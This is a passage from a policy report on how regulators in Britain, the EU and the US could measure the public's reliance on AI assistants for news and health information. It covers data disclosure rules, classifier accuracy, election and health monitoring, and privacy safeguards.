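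For a plurality decision, not knowing how people divide their attention between AI and other sources is a bigger problem than sampling error. It is why the previous section could only put AI's share of British news attention between about 4% and 12%. Doubling the sample wouldn't narrow that range, but adding a survey question about how much of their news each person got from each source would narrow it considerably.

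In its AI plan, published in June, Ofcom (2026) promises a research paper on how generative AI is affecting search engines, a study of how far people trust chatbots and why, and a pilot that uses language models to analyse news content. The pilot could help show who deserves credit for a story if Ofcom extended it to compare AI assistants' answers with the reports they draw on. None of these projects would measure how much of the public's information comes through AI systems.

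### Google search and the competition authority

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has gone further than Ofcom because it can order Google to provide data. Google handles more than 90% of British searches, and in October 2025 the CMA gave it "strategic market status", which lets the authority set rules for its conduct. The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) lists the rules it imposed on 3 June. Google must let publishers keep their content out of its generative AI, clearly and accurately credit the content it does use, and give publishers detailed figures on how people engage with their content in AI features. Google has nine months to comply, according to V2 Radio's *Google search given nine months to implement UK conduct requirement*.

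The CMA's full decision, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), requires Google to report how often a publisher's content appears in AI search features, how many clicks it gets there and the ratio between the two, all separately from ordinary search. Google must also label visits from AI features so that publishers can judge whether those readers stay, subscribe or leave at once.

Many publishers wanted separate figures for AI Overviews and for AI Mode, Google's conversational search. Google replied that people move between the two within one search, so separate counts would be volatile and would misrepresent what people do. The CMA didn't require the split. This makes the figures less useful for measurement, because glancing at two sentences above the links is very different from holding a ten-minute conversation, and a combined figure could rise or fall as the mix of the two changes.

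Each publisher will see only its own numbers. Publishers could pool them, but the total would count a summary once for each publisher it cites. A summary about a train strike that cites three newspapers would add three appearances to the total, though it was shown to one person, who may not have read it. The CMA keeps formal powers to gather evidence and has to review whether the rules work, so it could ask Google directly how many British searches produce a summary.

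The controls may be more useful than the figures. Google must let publishers withdraw single pages from AI features without harming their ranking in ordinary results. A newspaper could withdraw a random half of its recipes and compare the clicks on the two halves. This would show how being in a summary affects a page's traffic, but not how the summaries themselves affect it, since Google could still write one from another site's recipe.

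Some publishers doubt that withdrawing is a realistic option, given how prominent the summaries are. The think tank interface expects smaller outlets and those that depend on advertising to be especially vulnerable to lost traffic. The CMA says it is watching how AI in Google search develops and may act again. On 17 June it added a rule on data portability, according to *The tiger awakes*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe. If the rule makes search histories easier to export, it would also help researchers who rely on data donation.

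The EU is moving in a similar direction under the Digital Markets Act, its competition law for large platforms. Search Engine Journal reports that a July decision lets chatbots with a search function qualify for access to Google's search data if they meet the Act's definition of a search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the EU could eventually apply the Act to OpenAI, if the company meets the thresholds.

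### Elections and health emergencies

Speed matters more than precision in election monitoring. In 2026 Ofcom surveyed people immediately after the Scottish and Welsh parliamentary elections and the local and mayoral elections in parts of England. If 8% of 1,000 voters said they had asked a chatbot about the election, the margin of error would be about 1.7 percentage points, which is precise enough for the decisions an election authority has to make.

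But a survey after the vote comes too late to correct a chatbot that gives the wrong polling hours. Officials could put the same questions to every major assistant each day of the campaign, in each language voters use, and compare the answers with the official ones. This needs no data about users and no new law. However, officials would be guessing what voters ask and how they phrase it, and a false detail in the question made answers much worse in the accuracy tests described earlier. Donated chats from an earlier election would supply more realistic questions.

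If a batch of baby formula were contaminated, a health agency would need to know how many parents were asking AI assistants about it that day, where they lived and what the assistants were telling them. No company publishes this information. OpenAI's published statistics draw on a million messages a month, or about 33,000 a day worldwide. If 2% of those came from one country and 0.5% of that country's messages were about the formula, the sample would contain about three such messages a day, and a jump to six could easily be chance. The full log would be large enough to detect a change, since at the 2025 volume of 18 billion messages a week, the same percentages give about 250,000 messages a day.

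Even a reliable count of questions to AI assistants would need careful interpretation. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from searches, reported about twice the level that American health authorities recorded in the winter of 2012–13, probably in part because news coverage led healthy people to search. An agency could still treat a jump in questions as a reason to check assistants' answers. The Digital Services Act lets the European Commission order designated services to act in a crisis that seriously threatens public health, and from January this power should cover ChatGPT.

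### The United States

The United States appears to have no federal counterpart to the EU's user threshold or its access for researchers. Its limits on media ownership apply to broadcasters that need a licence, and AI assistants don't need one. The nearest thing to a standard is industry guidance, which isn't law. In July the Media Rating Council, which accredits audience measurement companies, issued interim guidance with nine principles on AI in media measurement, according to MediaPost's *MRC Issues 'Interim' Guidance On AI In Media Measurement* (2026).

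The Federal Trade Commission can order companies to answer detailed questions without accusing them of anything. In September 2025 it used this power to question seven companies, including OpenAI and Google's parent Alphabet, about chatbots that act as companions. It could ask the same companies how many Americans get health information from their assistants, and publish the totals.

A permanent disclosure law might conflict with the First Amendment. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they handle categories such as hate speech, ruling that it probably compelled them to speak on contested subjects. A rule that asked only for counts of users and messages would be easier to defend. The legal risk of requiring counts of news and health questions falls somewhere between the two.

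### What a disclosure rule could ask for

The simplest and most valuable disclosure would be the number of messages, conversations and users each company has in each country every month, with business and school accounts counted separately. Google would add the number of searches that showed an AI summary. With national totals, anyone could turn OpenAI's topic shares into numbers of questions.

The next requirement is a set of agreed categories, including at least news, health and elections. Every company should use the same written definitions, so that a figure of 2% means the same at OpenAI as at Google. A message should be able to carry more than one label, because a question about a measles outbreak is about both news and health. The definitions should also avoid naming products. The CMA dropped its plan to make Google list every product that its AI controls cover, because the list would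 have needed constant updating, and used a general description instead. A disclosure rule could similarly cover any answer that an AI system has worded for a person.

The companies would also have to publish how often their classifiers are wrong. In the earlier example, the classifier correctly labeled 97% of the messages that weren't about news. To measure that rate to within a quarter of a point, people would have to check about 18,000 such messages. A news share of 2% could then be estimated to within about 0.3 points. If the classifier were right 99.5% of the time, measuring its rate that precisely would take only about 3,100 messages. Because people have to read these messages, it would be best to use ones whose senders have agreed, such as donated chats, and run them through each company's classifier.

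An outside auditor would check that the totals match the server records, that the sample is random and that the company has declared what it leaves out. The Digital Services Act already requires independent audits of designated services, so neither the idea nor the cost is new to these companies. The rule could spare small firms by applying only above a threshold such as the EU's.

Such a rule would not cover AI-written web pages, because the companies don't know where their text ends up. But since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Act has required publishers to disclose AI-generated text that informs the public (Media and Journalism Research Center, *AI Transparency in European News Media*, 2026). Text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Counting labels would therefore miss most AI use in newsrooms, and detectors remain the better way to measure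 it.

### Whether to start now

According to Ofcom's plan for AI, 54% of British adults use AI tools, up from 31% in 2024. By November, two-thirds of adults and eight in ten children were using chatbots, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), though the questions may have differed between the two sources. Surveys that ask people what they read yesterday can't be run retrospectively, so such data for 2026 can only be collected that year.

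This argument is strong for surveys and diaries but weaker for company records. OpenAI recently recalculated its topic shares as far back as July 2024, so a regulator that waited until 2029 could probably still obtain counts for 2026, except for conversations that people had deleted by then. But it could not recover a record of people's other sources, such as the radio or a neighbour, because no company logs them. Funding a diary study is therefore more urgent than passing a disclosure law.

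Applying these laws also takes time. OpenAI declared 120 million monthly users in October 2025, and the Commission aimed by the first quarter of 2026 to decide whether to designate ChatGPT, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’* (2026). The Commission decided at the end of August, by which time the declared number had risen by a third. Counting the four months OpenAI has to comply, the process will have taken more than a year, even though the declared number was far above the threshold from the start.

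One argument for waiting is that few people depend on AI for news, so a regulator with a limited budget could reasonably spend it elsewhere. MediaPost's *When AI chatbots become the trusted news source* (2026) reports that only 1% call AI their main source, and that Amy Ross Arguedas, who co-wrote the Reuters Institute's report, takes this as a sign that AI complements other sources for most users. The institute's survey also found no growth in the use of chatbots for news in Britain over the past year (Tobitt, 2026, *Publishing trends for 2026*).

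But the main-source figure changes slowly and covers only news. Health questions are probably the better reason to begin monitoring, because people often ask an assistant about a symptom without asking anyone else. Measuring now, while the level is low, would also provide a baseline for later comparison.

A more serious objection is that companies will manipulate whatever number a law depends on. The EU counts users of ChatGPT's search function, and the model determines when a search runs, so a company with just over 45 million users could drop below that threshold by updating its assistant to search less often. There's no sign that anyone has done this, and it would be pointless for ChatGPT. The best protection is to collect several numbers that are hard to push in the same direction. A company that wants to look small to a regulator usually wants to look large to advertisers, so the law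 could require it to give both the same figure. Independent surveys would catch a large discrepancy.

### Counting questions without learning who asked them

People tell AI assistants about pregnancies, debts and immigration problems. A government that can find out how many people ask about abortion pills may later want to know who they are, and some people would stop asking if they thought it could identify them. The risk depends mostly on who holds the messages.

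The safest arrangement is the one suggested earlier for OpenAI, in which the company runs the count itself and hands over only noisy totals, so no new copy of anyone's conversations is made. The noise should hide everything one person sent, because someone with a chronic illness may ask forty questions in a month, and hiding only a single message would protect that person much less. This arrangement needs the auditor because outsiders can't check the count.

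An independent body, such as a university institute, could keep a sample of conversations from people who have agreed to share them. Researchers could then test new categories on the sample without going back to the AI company. But any store of private conversations attracts hackers and court orders, and a university has less money than OpenAI to resist either.

National statistical agencies have the best legal safeguards for personal data. In Britain and the EU, they may use it only for statistics, and British staff who disclose it commit a crime. The agencies also know how to run surveys and withhold counts small enough to identify people. But they are part of the state, and a later government could change the law. They should write the definitions and combine the companies' totals with their own surveys, but never receive users' messages.

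Adding noise to aggregate figures can hide whether a particular person asked about abortion pills. But if 3,000 people in one district asked, the published figure will still be close to 3,000, and a hostile official could act on that. The same goes for questions about asylum or joining a protest. The rule should therefore set a short public list of categories, let only an independent body add to it, and allow figures on sensitive subjects to be published only for whole countries. A health agency tracking contaminated baby formula would lose some local detail, which seems acceptable outside an emergency.
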